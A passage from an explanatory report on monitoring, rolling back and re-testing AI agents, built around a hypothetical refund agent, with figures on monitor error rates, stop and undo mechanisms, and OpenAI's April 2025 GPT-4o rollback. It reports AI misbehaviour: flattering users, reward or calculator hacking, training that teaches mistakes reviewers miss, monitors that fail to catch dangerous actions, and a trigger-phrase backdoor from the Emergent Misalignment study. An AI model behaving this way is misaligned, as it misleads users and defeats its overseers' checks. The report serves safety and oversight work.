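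The quick filter alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With the slower check added, false alarms fell to 0.4% but misses rose to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the system detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

The 17% comes from only 52 real actions, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic took those actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing from the sample, and an alarm might miss a larger share of those.

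A monitor with a low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the refund agent makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 tasks, and the shop's monitor checks each task once with the error rates above. The table covers 100,000 tasks, or 50 days' work, in which the agent makes ten serious mistakes on average.

| | Quick filter alone | With the slower check |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes caught | 9.3 | 8.3 |
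| False alarms | About 8,500 | About 400 |
| False alarms a day | 170 | 8 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1 in 900 | 1 in 50 |

With both checks, the monitor flags only 0.4% of good work, but 98% of its alarms are false because the fault is so rare that the flagged good work outnumbers all the real mistakes. In general, if *p* is the chance of a fault, *c* the share of faults the monitor catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

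Whether that is acceptable depends on costs. If staff spend $3 worth of time on each alarm, using both checks costs the shop about $150 for every mistake caught. Using the quick filter alone would cost about $24,000 more and catch about one more mistake. The extra spending makes no sense for an agent that can lose at most $500 on a refund, but it might for one that could leak the whole customer database. The calculation assumes that staff examine the fiftieth alarm as carefully as the first, which Anthropic's experiment with testers gives reason to doubt.

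Long tasks add to the problem because they give the monitor more chances to be wrong. If 0.4% of actions trigger a false alarm, a task with 100 actions has about a 33% chance of at least one. If every alarm ended the task, people would soon switch the monitor off. When auto mode blocks an action, it therefore gives the agent the reason, and the agent usually finds a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Anthropic's system stops the agent and asks a person, or ends the run if no person is there. A shop could likewise hold a single payment on a weak suspicion but require stronger evidence before switching off the agent.

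### Delay, and who may stop the agent

A check on single actions can work before any harm occurs. A trajectory monitor needs enough steps to show where the agent is heading, so it might stop the $900 claim after the third or fourth payment. Monitoring totals takes longer still. In a shop that normally refuses 100 of 2,000 claims a day, the daily count typically varies by about 10 by chance, so an alarm set at 130 would rarely sound by accident. If the refusal rate rises from 5% to 6%, the average becomes 120, and the alarm will sound on only about one day in five. A weekly count works better, because the average rises from 700 to 840 and an alarm set at 780 would almost certainly sound in the first full week.

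That week contains 14,000 claims. In a trial that gives the agent 1% of the work, it would take 700 days to collect that many. A small trial can still catch a wrong payment or a suspicious trajectory, but it is nearly useless for detecting a small change in a total.

Someone also needs to be able to act on an alarm. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* lists Claude Code as an agent that its user can stop at any time, but that helps only if the user is watching and can reach the controls, which Summer Yue could not. A stop control should work from anywhere and should cut off the agent's tools rather than send it a message it may ignore. Software should also be able to stop the agent when nobody is on duty, since an agent that handles 200,000 tasks a day completes more than 8,000 an hour.

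Restarting the agent calls for more caution than stopping it, because an unwise restart lets the harm continue, while an unnecessary stop usually wastes some time. OpenAI's monitor leaves the decision to the user. The user knows the task well but also wants it finished, and may have been reading the agent's arguments for hours. For a serious alarm, the shop could let any employee stop the agent but allow only someone who did not assign the work to restart it.

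### Watching after the trial

Monitoring has to continue after the trial because rare faults and small changes in totals may not have shown up by then, and because a manager no longer corrects the agent's mistakes before they reach customers.

The shop can reduce its checks without ending them. If staff review a random 2% of the work, they read 40 cases a day. Provided they recognise the faults they see, they will find a fault that affects 1% of cases every two or three days, but one that affects 1 in 10,000 only about every 250 days. The shop therefore needs targeted alarms for rare faults. Random checks also include cases that set off no alarm, so the shop can use them to estimate what its alarms miss. It can compare the rates it finds with forecasts made before release, as OpenAI did with Deployment Simulation.

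### The privacy cost of the record

Monitoring an agent requires records of real work. The record of a refund agent's work may contain a customer's name, address, purchases and bank details, along with anything the customer said about a late payment or an illness. Keeping it creates another copy of this information that someone could steal or misuse. The record also covers employees, including which manager approved what and how quickly.

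*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends logs that reveal any tampering, with personal details removed or minimised where necessary. It also recommends limits on how long an agent's memory keeps sensitive data and who can see it, and the shop could apply the same limits to its logs. But removing details can hide faults. If the software deletes every account number, nobody can later see that a refund went to the wrong account. The shop could instead replace each number with a code that stays the same throughout the log, so that a reviewer can see whether two accounts match without learning either number. It could also keep full trajectories until the complaint period ends, and only the totals after that.

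Stricter privacy protections weaken the evidence available to researchers, as in Anthropic's autonomy study. When Anthropic later compared manual approval with auto mode in real use, it examined only sessions flagged by its safety systems, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. Among these sessions, unintended serious harm appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But people who share their data may differ from those who have good reason to refuse, such as companies with confidential code.

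## Rolling back an agent and undoing what it did

Suppose the refund shop releases a new version of its agent on Monday. On Wednesday, staff discover that it sometimes pays the same claim twice. By then it has made 60 double payments, wrongly refused refunds to 15 customers and sent one customer's address to another customer. A manager who tells staff to "roll it back" could mean any of four things.

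| Response | What the shop does | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Stops the agent from taking further steps | Half-finished cases and all earlier mistakes |
| Narrowing permissions | Takes away the payment tool but lets the agent answer questions | The fault itself and all earlier mistakes |
| Restoring an earlier version | Brings back last week's model, instructions, tools and settings | All earlier mistakes |
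| Reversing effects | Recovers the money, reopens the refused claims and apologises | The fault itself, and any harm that nobody can reverse |

If the shop restores last week's version at noon on Wednesday, new claims get one payment each again. But 60 customers still have money that isn't theirs, 15 still believe they have lost their claims, and a stranger still knows someone's address. Staff have to deal with each case separately. To find the cases, they need a log that records which version took each action.

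Pausing an agent can itself cause harm. If the software stops the agent after it has promised a refund but before it has paid, the customer waits for money that isn't coming. Staff therefore need a list of open cases as well as a stop button.

A fault can also survive a rollback in the agent's memory. If the faulty version noted that a customer was still owed $40, the restored version may read the note and pay again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, treats reverting a stored note and reversing a payment as separate kinds of rollback. Most of the systems it covers don't record which decisions relied on which note. In such a system, the shop could delete the bad note but not trace the payments it led to.

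### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In one well-documented case, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and restored an earlier version. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. In one stage of training, the model writes responses, several reward signals rate them, and training adjusts the model towards the higher-rated ones. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to improve the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

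Offline evaluations generally looked good before the release, and the small number of users who got the new version in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and none of the release evaluations measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call".

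Approval was a poor measure because the model had been trained partly on thumbs-up ratings, and such a model will probably get more of them in an A/B test whether or not its answers are better. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers. The testers' doubts were vague, though, and a company that held back every update a tester disliked would release very little. A more practical response would have been to delay the release until someone had found out what felt wrong.

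OpenAI started the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it on Friday. It watched early use for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The gradual release gave little protection because OpenAI took longer to recognise the fault than to release the update to everyone. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new system prompt quickly reduced much of the harm because OpenAI did not have to replace the model, but it also created another new version, made in a hurry. The full rollback was slower because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. Restoring the old model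 could not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice.

OpenAI promised to let problems with deception, reliability or personality block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results were good. It would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to testers' impressions, and release some updates first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase. It would also improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

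Some of OpenAI's later work fits these promises, such as Deployment Simulation and the alignment evaluation that could block internal use of GPT-6 Astra. Neither proves that OpenAI would now hold back an update because a few testers find it odd, even if users like it. Outsiders will find that promise hard to check because they seldom see the updates a company holds back.

### Keeping an upgrade provisional

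OpenAI had to decide over a weekend what to do about an update that everyone already had. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose preparing for that decision by treating an upgrade as provisional even after it goes live. They designed their method for robots whose skills, such as grasping an object, are software modules that engineers can replace one at a time.

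Before a new module takes over, the system checks four things:

- whether the rest of the robot's software can still use it
- whether the existing rules cover what it may do
- whether it behaves acceptably compared with the old module
- whether the robot could recover if it failed, which includes checking that the old module will still load

The module then runs in a sandbox and in shadow mode. Once it is active, monitoring has four possible outcomes: continue, restrict the module, escalate the case or roll back.

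Rollback can take three forms. A hard rollback removes the module immediately. A soft rollback takes it out of service but returns it to the sandbox or to shadow running so engineers can study it. A rollback by profile limits the module to lower-risk settings, such as simulation instead of a room with people. In the refund shop, a hard rollback would withdraw the new version, a soft one would let it draft decisions that nobody carries out, and a rollback by profile would let it handle only refunds under $20.

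The recovery check is needed because an upgrade can break the procedure for undoing it. Qin and colleagues give the example of a new grasping module that uses 40% more force and skips an alignment check. Each grasp stays within the force limit, so a monitor that checks actions one at a time detects no problem. But the rollback procedure relied on the alignment check, so it may no longer work.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to grasp, align and place objects. They mixed deliberately faulty upgrades with good ones and compared three policies. The table gives averages for the final round of upgrades over 15 runs.

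| | No upgrades | Immediate upgrades | Governed upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Policy violations | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

Compared with no upgrades, governed upgrades raised task completion by 1.9 percentage points and immediate upgrades raised it by 7.4. Qin and colleagues' method therefore kept about a quarter of the gain, which doesn't support their conclusion that it keeps most of the benefit of upgrading. Results varied a lot between runs, so that fraction is uncertain. The improvement in safety is much clearer, although the researchers planted the faults themselves and based them on the same four categories as their checks.

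In another test, the researchers activated upgrades and then disturbed the robot, for instance by adding noise to its sensors or delaying its motors. Rollback restored safe operation in 79.6% of 240 attempts. The simulator can reset the arm instantly, but a real arm might be holding something or touching someone, which could make rollback harder. The researchers estimated from their recorded data that only 58.3% of rollbacks would have succeeded without the recovery check before activation. A team should therefore rehearse its rollback before it gives a new version real work.

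### Which effects can be reversed

A simulator can restore the robot's surroundings along with its software. The refund shop can't do this, so it needs to know which of its agent's actions it can reverse. *Task-State Governance* (2026) sorts actions into three classes.

| Class | What is possible afterwards | Example from the paper | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Restoring the earlier state exactly | Ticking a box on a form before submitting it | Adding an internal label to an order |
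| Compensable | Offsetting the effect with a new action | Sending a mistaken notification, then a cancellation | Paying a refund twice, then recovering the extra money |
| Irreversible | Neither | Deleting an account's archives | Sending one customer's address to another |

How fully an action can be undone can depend on timing and on the service involved. A bank may be able to stop a payment for an hour but not after that. *NaSh* (2025) suggests that online services should attach to their responses information about undoing an action, including any deadline. For example, a cloud service might let a customer cancel a rented computer but not refund the fee.

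*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the agent must already have the authority to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. Deleting a public message, for example, does not erase what its readers have learned. Similarly, OpenAI withdrew code that its long-running model had submitted publicly, but other contestants had already used the method in it.

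People can disagree about these classes. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools on a five-level scale. Sufi, who helped design the scheme, then reviewed 148 of them with help from an AI system, and his ratings matched the draft for only 75. He put 67 tools in a more severe class, partly because he made different assumptions about who might see a change and who could repair it. Their software treats an unrecognised tool as irreversible, which is a sensible default given this much disagreement.

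### Checkpoints, transactions and delayed actions

A checkpoint is a saved state that software can return to. Restoring one works well for files that only the agent uses, but restoring a shared file can destroy other people's work. Similarly, a shop that restored Monday's order database on Wednesday would lose two days of new orders. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a whole file removed both the agent's edit and someone else's later edit. Removing only the agent's change worked when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When they overlapped, the procedure left the conflict unresolved.

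The checkpoint also has to cover the agent's context and its surroundings. If the software restores only the context, the agent has no record of having paid a customer and may pay them again. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores both together and keeps information from the failed attempt so the agent can avoid repeating its mistake.

A transaction is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to an agent's whole task. The agent changes a hidden copy of the files, and its outgoing messages wait in an outbox. The software then checks the task as a whole, and either applies the changes and releases the messages or discards both. In one example, an agent reads a log containing a secret key, summarises it and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks normal, but together they could reveal the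 key.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks. It stopped the harmful effect in all of them, while methods modelled on existing defences stopped it in 14. The comparison favours Cordon because the researchers built the tasks around risks that become visible only across several steps. In a separate test of five failed tasks, undoing the local changes took a median of about four milliseconds. Cordon can't recall a message once it has left the outbox.

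*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines delay with compensation. In its example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, and then emails a confirmation. The bookings go through immediately because the agent can cancel them, sometimes for a fee. The software holds the email until the whole trip is settled. If the flight booking fails, the software cancels the other bookings and discards the email.

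The researchers compared ways of handling 500 emails that should never have gone out, because something else in the task had failed or changed.

| Method | Emails sent by mistake |
|---|---|
| Atomix, holding each email until the task is settled | 0 of 500 |
| Returning to a checkpoint and trying again | 200 of 500 |
| Acting immediately and compensating afterwards | 400 of 500 |
| No protection | 500 of 500 |
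| Atomix, with the email tool in the wrong class | 300 of 500 |

Compensation did badly because nobody can unsend an email, and the checkpoint method sometimes sent emails again when it repeated a step. Two other methods that held emails back also sent none by mistake, so the delay matters more than Atomix's particular design. Every method delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. The result for the wrongly classified tool shows that such a system depends on an accurate list of irreversible actions.

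Delaying an action works only if the agent can continue without its result. The refund agent can hold a final confirmation, but it can't hold a request for a photograph of the kettle until the end of the case, because it needs the customer's reply. In a long dispute, it may have to send several letters before anyone can check the task as a whole.

### Compensating actions can fail too

In the 1980s, database researchers developed the saga, a method for handling long jobs. It divides a job into steps and pairs each step with an action that compensates for it. If a later step fails, the software carries out the compensating actions in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026) describes two adaptations for AI agents. SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions when it plans the work, and STRATUS has a separate undo agent that keeps a list of the actions taken so far.

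A compensating action has its own permissions, dependencies and ways of failing, as *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out. The refund agent may have permission to pay customers but not to charge their cards. Even if it can, a card may have expired, or the charge may push a customer into debt. *Agent libOS* (2026) requires separate authorisation for any compensating action. This is a sensible rule for a shop, since an agent that has just made 60 wrong payments shouldn't decide by itself to take the money back.

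It is sometimes unclear whether there is anything to undo. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests recovery separately from ordinary skill, includes a case where a payment goes through but the confirmation never arrives, so the agent receives only a timeout error. If the agent tries again, it may pay twice. If it reverses a payment that never happened, it takes money the customer doesn't owe. The usual protection is to give each payment a unique identifier so that the payment service can detect and ignore repeated requests. If the service doesn't support this, the agent should check the account before doing anything else.

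Compensation is harder still when several agents work on the same records, because undoing one agent's change may affect what another has done since. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that the agents may then need to coordinate their compensating actions.

### Why irreversible actions need approval first

Suppose an action is wrong with probability *p* and causes a loss *L* if nobody corrects it. A reviewer catches a share *c* of the errors, and the shop can recover a share *r* of the loss afterwards. On average, reviewing the action beforehand saves *p* × *c* × *L*, while reviewing it afterwards saves *p* × *c* × *r* × *L*.

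If the action is fully reversible, *r* is 1 and the two reviews save the same amount, so the agent can act immediately and staff can check later. If the action is irreversible, *r* is 0 and a later review recovers nothing, though it may help the shop avoid repeating the mistake. Only approval beforehand can prevent the loss. The *Five-Plane* paper similarly recommends classifying actions in advance and requiring explicit authorisation for those that nobody can compensate for.

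The formula also shows when a person's approval is worth the cost. Suppose 1% of an agent's irreversible payments are wrong and a manager catches half of the errors. Reviewing a $900 payment then saves $4.50 on average, which justifies $3 of the manager's time. Reviewing a $20 payment saves 10 cents, so an automatic check makes more sense.

Asking a person to approve every action that is hard to undo would produce too many requests. When Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 1,209 harmless test tasks that agents had already completed, their software would have asked for approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per task. At that rate, a shop with 2,000 requests a day would face about 3,150 approvals, and few managers would read them all carefully. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, but a refund agent writes to nearly every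 customer, and a sent letter can't be taken back. Software could release routine letters after checking the recipient, and send a manager only those that contain personal data or refuse a large claim.

### When the earlier version is no help

The shop can restore an earlier version only if it still has one it can use. If the shop rents its model, the developer may have retired the old one. The shop can keep its own instructions and tools, but combining them with a newer model creates a new version with no trial record. Before starting a trial, the shop should find out how long the developer will keep the old model available.

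A company can also make its own agent hard to restore by cancelling its credentials. IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent* advises companies to cancel an agent's keys and other credentials, which an attacker could otherwise use. The article also quotes Guy Bourgault of the technology company Concentrix, who recommends deactivating an agent without fully removing it, and archiving its instructions and other materials in case the company needs it back quickly. A shop can follow both recommendations and still restore the agent quickly if it practises issuing new keys. Otherwise, it may restore the agent in minutes but need a day to give it access to the order system.

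The old version may also be unsafe. If the shop replaced it because a swindler had learned how to make it pay twice, going back would expose the shop to the same trick. A developer can face the same problem. Going back from Astra to GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, would restore a model that did much worse in OpenAI's simulated hacking tests. If both versions have serious faults, the shop can pause the agent or take away its payment tool while staff handle refunds.

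Sometimes the old version is safe but can misread records written by the new one. Suppose the new version can pay partial refunds and records them in a new field. The old version doesn't read that field, so after a rollback it treats the order as unrefunded and refunds the full amount. The shop can avoid this by keeping its records readable by both versions until the trial ends. It should also test the old version on records that the new one has written.

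Users may object to losing the new version even if it is faulty. The people in OpenAI's small test seemed to like the flattering GPT-4o. There are also more reasonable objections, since staff may have reorganised their work around the new version and a full rollback removes its improvements along with its faults. The shop can reduce these objections by telling staff from the start that the new version is provisional. It can also leave the old version handling part of the work until the trial ends, so that staff stay familiar with it and it keeps running on current data.

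## Whether a record survives retraining

Suppose the refund agent completes its trial with 30,000 clean tasks, which rules out a failure rate above about one in 10,000. A week later the shop rewords the agent's letters, adds a tool that cancels subscriptions, or moves to a newly trained model. Each of these changes makes a new version that, strictly speaking, has not passed the trial. The shop needs to know how well the old record predicts the new version's mistakes.

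### Three rules for deciding

The strictest rule restarts the trial after every change. A trial of 30,000 tasks takes the refund shop 15 days, so if it edits the instructions every two weeks, it will never finish one. An agent with memory would be even less likely to finish, because its notes change with every customer. The rule also discourages repairs, because staff may leave a misleading sentence in place if correcting it requires another 15 days of close supervision.

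A looser rule restarts the trial only after a change above a certain size, but size is hard to define. An edit of a few characters can raise the refund limit from $100 to $1,000, while a rewrite of every letter template may not alter a single payment. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), which describes agents at the bank Nubank, says that changing one step of a routine does not require retesting the whole prompt. That is probably true of most small edits, but the 25-word limit that Anthropic added to Claude Code was also a single instruction, and it made the agent's code worse.

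*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) sorts changes by what they affect. That is a better measure of a change than the number of words it alters. New wording is low-impact if permissions and tools stay the same. Changes to memory retrieval or the order of work are medium-impact, and changes to financial operations or access to sensitive data are high-impact. Lonkar uses these classes to decide how cautiously to introduce a change and who must approve it, but even a low-impact change has to pass a test.

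Under the third rule, the old record counts in proportion to how similar the two versions are. This can greatly understate the new version's failure rate. Suppose the shop replays the 30,000 requests and the new version makes the same decision as the old one in 99% of them. Crediting it with 99% of the record, or 29,700 clean tasks, would imply that it fails at most about once in 10,000. But it could be wrong in all 300 cases where it differs, which would make its failure rate 1%, a hundred times that limit.

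The new version can fail only where the old one would have failed too or where the two differ. If *p* is the old version's failure rate and *d* is the share of decisions that differ, the new version's failure rate is at most *p* + *d*. Staff can tighten this limit by reading the 300 differing cases. If the new version was right in all of them, then by the rule of three, its failures where the versions differ affect at most about 0.01% of requests. Adding the old version's limit of 0.01% gives 0.02%, or one in 5,000, with at least 90% confidence, because each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong. The shop then keeps most of the value of its record after checking 300 cases instead of 30,000.

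The calculation works best for single decisions, such as whether to pay a claim, because replay is less reliable for long disputes. It also covers only requests like the recorded ones, so it would not detect a change in behaviour that only an unusual request would trigger.

### How a small change in training can spread

An engineer who edits an agent's instructions can at least read what changed. Retraining adjusts weights that the model uses for many kinds of task, and nobody can tell from the new weights which behaviour will change. The same training examples may also teach different habits. A model that learns to refuse ten fraudulent claims may have learned to recognise forged receipts or to distrust customers.

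Such a lesson can spread far beyond the training task. In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that they had trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The effect did not appear when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The code alone therefore cannot explain the result, and the intention implied by the examples seems to be what mattered.

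In another version of the experiment, the training examples contained insecure code only when a trigger phrase was present. The model then misbehaved on unrelated questions when the phrase appeared and looked normal otherwise. In a replay without the phrase, the old and new models would have looked very similar.

These researchers deliberately used bad examples, so their result doesn't show that ordinary retraining usually does this. But developers have seen milder unintended behavior, including GPT-5.1's calculator hacking and the flattery that followed the combined changes in the GPT-4o update. The amount of new training data is therefore a poor measure of how much of the old record still applies.

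### Testing each update against the version it replaces

Lonkar proposes a procedure for agents that keep suggesting changes to their own prompts, memory or tools. An update passes through four states:

- **Candidate:** the proposed version is frozen, so nobody can adjust it during the test.
- **Audit-passed:** it has passed tests on fresh tasks and met the mandatory rules, such as limits on its permissions.
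- **Canary:** it does a limited amount of live work.
- **Committed:** it becomes the regular version.

If the new version fails in the canary state, the previous version is restored. The agent may not modify itself during that state, because staff would then be watching a version that never took the test.

In the test, the candidate and an older version do the same tasks, and a grader scores both from 0 to 1. The candidate must beat the current version by a set margin on at least one main objective, such as correct decisions. It must also stay within a set tolerance of a fixed reference version on every protected ability, such as checking identities. The fixed reference reveals losses that build up over many updates. If the shop compared each update only with the one before it, twenty updates that each lost one percentage point could lower the score by 20 points without any single loss looking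 serious. When the reference becomes outdated, its replacement must pass a "bridge test" against it, and the losses allowed in successive bridge tests add up to a known total.

The grader is often another model, and it may favour the candidate's style. Lonkar therefore has a more trusted procedure, such as expert reviewers who don't know which version they are judging, score a separate sample of tasks. Let *D* be the candidate's average lead according to the grader over *n* tasks, and *B* the average amount by which the grader exaggerates that lead, measured over *m* other tasks. If *e* is the allowed chance of error in each measurement, the lead that counts is

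*D* − √(2 ln(1/*e*)/*n*) − *B* − √(8 ln(1/*e*)/*m*)

The two square roots allow for bad luck in the samples. Suppose the grader gives a candidate a lead of 0.15 but exaggerates that lead by 0.25, so the candidate is actually 0.10 worse. With 20,000 tasks in each sample and an *e* of 0.76%, the lead after deductions is 0.15 − 0.02 − 0.25 − 0.04, or about −0.17. If the required lead is 0.05, the candidate clearly fails.

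Lonkar tested the procedure in a simulation of 3,000 campaigns, each with ten candidate updates that each had an even chance of being harmful. Without the correction for the grader, 2,997 campaigns accepted at least one harmful update. With the correction, none did. Only about three campaigns would be expected to have no harmful candidates, so the uncorrected test accepted a harmful update in practically every campaign that contained one.

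The correction makes the procedure reject some good updates when samples are small. With 5,000 tasks in each sample, it accepted only 53% to 76% of good updates, depending on how much the grader exaggerated, while with 20,000 it accepted them all. The correction also depends on checking the grader against a representative sample. When the grader exaggerated by 0.25 in the real test but only by 0.05 in that sample, all 3,000 campaigns accepted a harmful update.

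The simulation used no real agent, so it confirms the arithmetic but provides little evidence of how the procedure would work in a company. The procedure also needs large samples. With three tests, Lonkar's planning formula requires 84,564 tasks per test for the first update to detect a lead of 0.10 beyond the threshold. That is 42 days of the refund shop's requests, even if the three tests can share the same tasks. The formula is deliberately cautious, and a shop might need fewer tasks. Average scores can also hide rare disasters, so Lonkar recommends separate hard limits for those.

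### Approving a range of changes in advance

Makers of medical devices face a similar problem, because a program that reads scans may improve with new training data after a regulator has approved it. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers submit a predetermined change control plan with their application. If the FDA authorises the device with its plan, the maker can carry out the changes listed in the plan without applying again for each one.

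| Part | What it contains | What a refund shop might write |
|---|---|---|
| Description of Modifications | The specific changes planned | Move to the supplier's next model; raise the refund limit to $150 |
| Modification Protocol | How the maker will develop, test and introduce each change | Replay 30,000 requests, read every differing decision, start with 1% of the work, and stop after any payment to a wrong account |
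| Impact Assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the maker will reduce the risks | Larger refunds may attract fraud, so a manager checks all those above $100 |

The protocol has to state its pass marks beforehand. In a related draft for medical devices in general, the agency recommends a table showing which tests belong to which change, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024). The agency also asks makers to list only a few specific changes that they can verify. King & Spalding, another law firm, quotes the draft's warning against listing "any/all modifications that a manufacturer may possibly make."

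The FDA first issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 (Ropes & Gray, 2024). The current version, from August 2025, is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. It also explains when a change still requires a new application, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). The FDA had not finalised its draft guidance for devices in general by May 2026.

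This approach avoids measuring the size of a change. People can approve a change in advance if they can describe it and write a test for it, and any other change needs a new decision. The refund shop could adopt the same rule, although it has no regulator to object if its tests are too easy. The weakness is that a plan lists only the changes people intend to make. It can include "Move to the supplier's next model", but nobody can list everything that model will do differently.

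The FDA is considering this difficulty. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and invited comments until October 19. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that these devices can change through their model, prompts, guardrails or user interface. The agency is considering testing general competence first, in a way modelled on the training of doctors, and then gathering evidence from realistic use, such as shadow running. The discussion paper is not guidance and creates no new requirements.

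### Moving a working agent to a new model

One of Nubank's agents answers customers who ask where their new bank card is, and can issue a replacement. Gupta and colleagues treat a new model like any other change to the agent and run all their tests before switching. A new version then starts with 1–5% of the traffic while the bank watches customer satisfaction, errors and how often the agent passes customers to staff.

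When the team replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5, the agent stopped looking up the customer's information before answering. GPT-4.1 had inferred this step from the context, but the instructions had never included it, and GPT-5 followed them more literally. The team added one rule requiring the agent to call its tools before answering when it needed customer data, and the agent resumed the lookups. With this rule, the GPT-5 version failed less often in every test category except conciseness, and it also did better with real customers.

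So the old instructions were incomplete, but the GPT-4.1 record could not have shown this, because in every recorded case the agent looked up the data without being told to. A shop that changes its model should therefore search its records for useful things the agent does without being told, and either add them to the instructions or test whether the new model does them.

The paper's best-known figures compare the agent with its first version, which could search help pages and transfer customers but could not act on an account. Satisfaction with the agent rose by 37 points, and the share of customers who solved their problem without staff rose by 29 points. Gupta and colleagues don't give separate figures for how much the new model changed either measure.

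They also report that versions with fewer failures in testing tended to satisfy customers more. The two best versions cut the average failure rate by about 20 to 25 points and produced the largest gain in satisfaction, while one that barely improved in testing brought almost no gain. This is encouraging evidence for testing before a switch, though it comes from about ten versions of one agent. The tests are also not very precise. After tuning, four of the automatic graders agreed with the bank's specialists in 73% to 89% of cases. Such graders can detect a large improvement, but they could miss a small increase in a serious fault when the model changes.

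Other companies have had mixed results. *Companiile descoperă că schimbarea unui model AI nu se face cu un*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports an October 2026 VentureBeat survey of people who work on AI projects in companies with at least 100 employees. In the survey, 47% said their organisation had replaced the model in a working AI system during the previous 12 months. Of these, 55% found the new model at least as good, while 45% saw worse results, had to rebuild part of the application or went back to the old model. Only 13% found the switch almost effortless. Surveys like this depend heavily on who answers, but the results do not support carrying the old record over unchecked.

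### Retraining on the failures a trial found

A trial that finds failures also provides examples for retraining the agent. Suppose the refund agent wrongly pays 40 claims with altered receipts, and the shop retrains it on all 40. The new version refuses every one. It may have learned to recognise altered receipts in general, or only those 40. The shop can't tell which, because it has no other examples to test the agent on.

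It could have trained the agent on 20 of the claims and kept the other 20 for testing. If the new version refuses 18 of the 20 it has never seen, the repair probably extends to similar claims. If it refuses only three, the agent has mostly memorised the training claims. Once someone studies the two failures and retrains the agent on them, the reserved claims can no longer serve as a fair test. Lonkar likewise requires new tasks whenever someone uses a test result to modify a candidate.

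Records of old failures are still useful after retraining because they can be turned into tests, as OpenAI did with incidents involving its long-running model. Failing such a test can show that a known fault has come back, but passing shows very little if the new version was trained on the tests.

Retraining may also remove the failures that people notice and leave the rest. Suppose the agent makes 100 wrong payments and reviewers catch 50, all of them based on obviously altered receipts. After retraining, the agent refuses such receipts but still accepts the better forgeries. Reviewers find nothing wrong, although the agent still makes half as many mistakes as before. If the shop trains the agent by rewarding decisions that reviewers approve, the training may even teach it to make mistakes that look correct.

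### Trying again until something passes

Repeated trials also give a faulty agent more chances to pass by luck, even if every trial uses new tasks. An agent that fails once in 100 tasks on average has a 37% chance of completing a 100-task trial without a failure. If it fails the trial and the shop retrains it without fixing the fault, it has another 37% chance in the next trial. The chance that it passes at least one of *k* trials is 1 − 0.63ᵏ, which reaches 90% at the fifth trial.

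One remedy is to make the trial stricter with each attempt. The shop can decide that a version with this failure rate should have at most a 5% chance of ever passing, however often it tries. It allows a 2.5% chance of passing on the first attempt, 1.25% on the second, and half the previous allowance on each later one, so the total never exceeds 5%.

| Attempt | Chance the faulty agent has passed by now, if each trial has 100 tasks | Clean tasks required under the stricter rule | Chance it has passed by now under the stricter rule |
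|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 368 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 60% | 437 | 3.7% |
| 3 | 75% | 505 | 4.3% |
| 4 | 84% | 574 | 4.6% |
| 5 | 90% | 643 | 4.7% |

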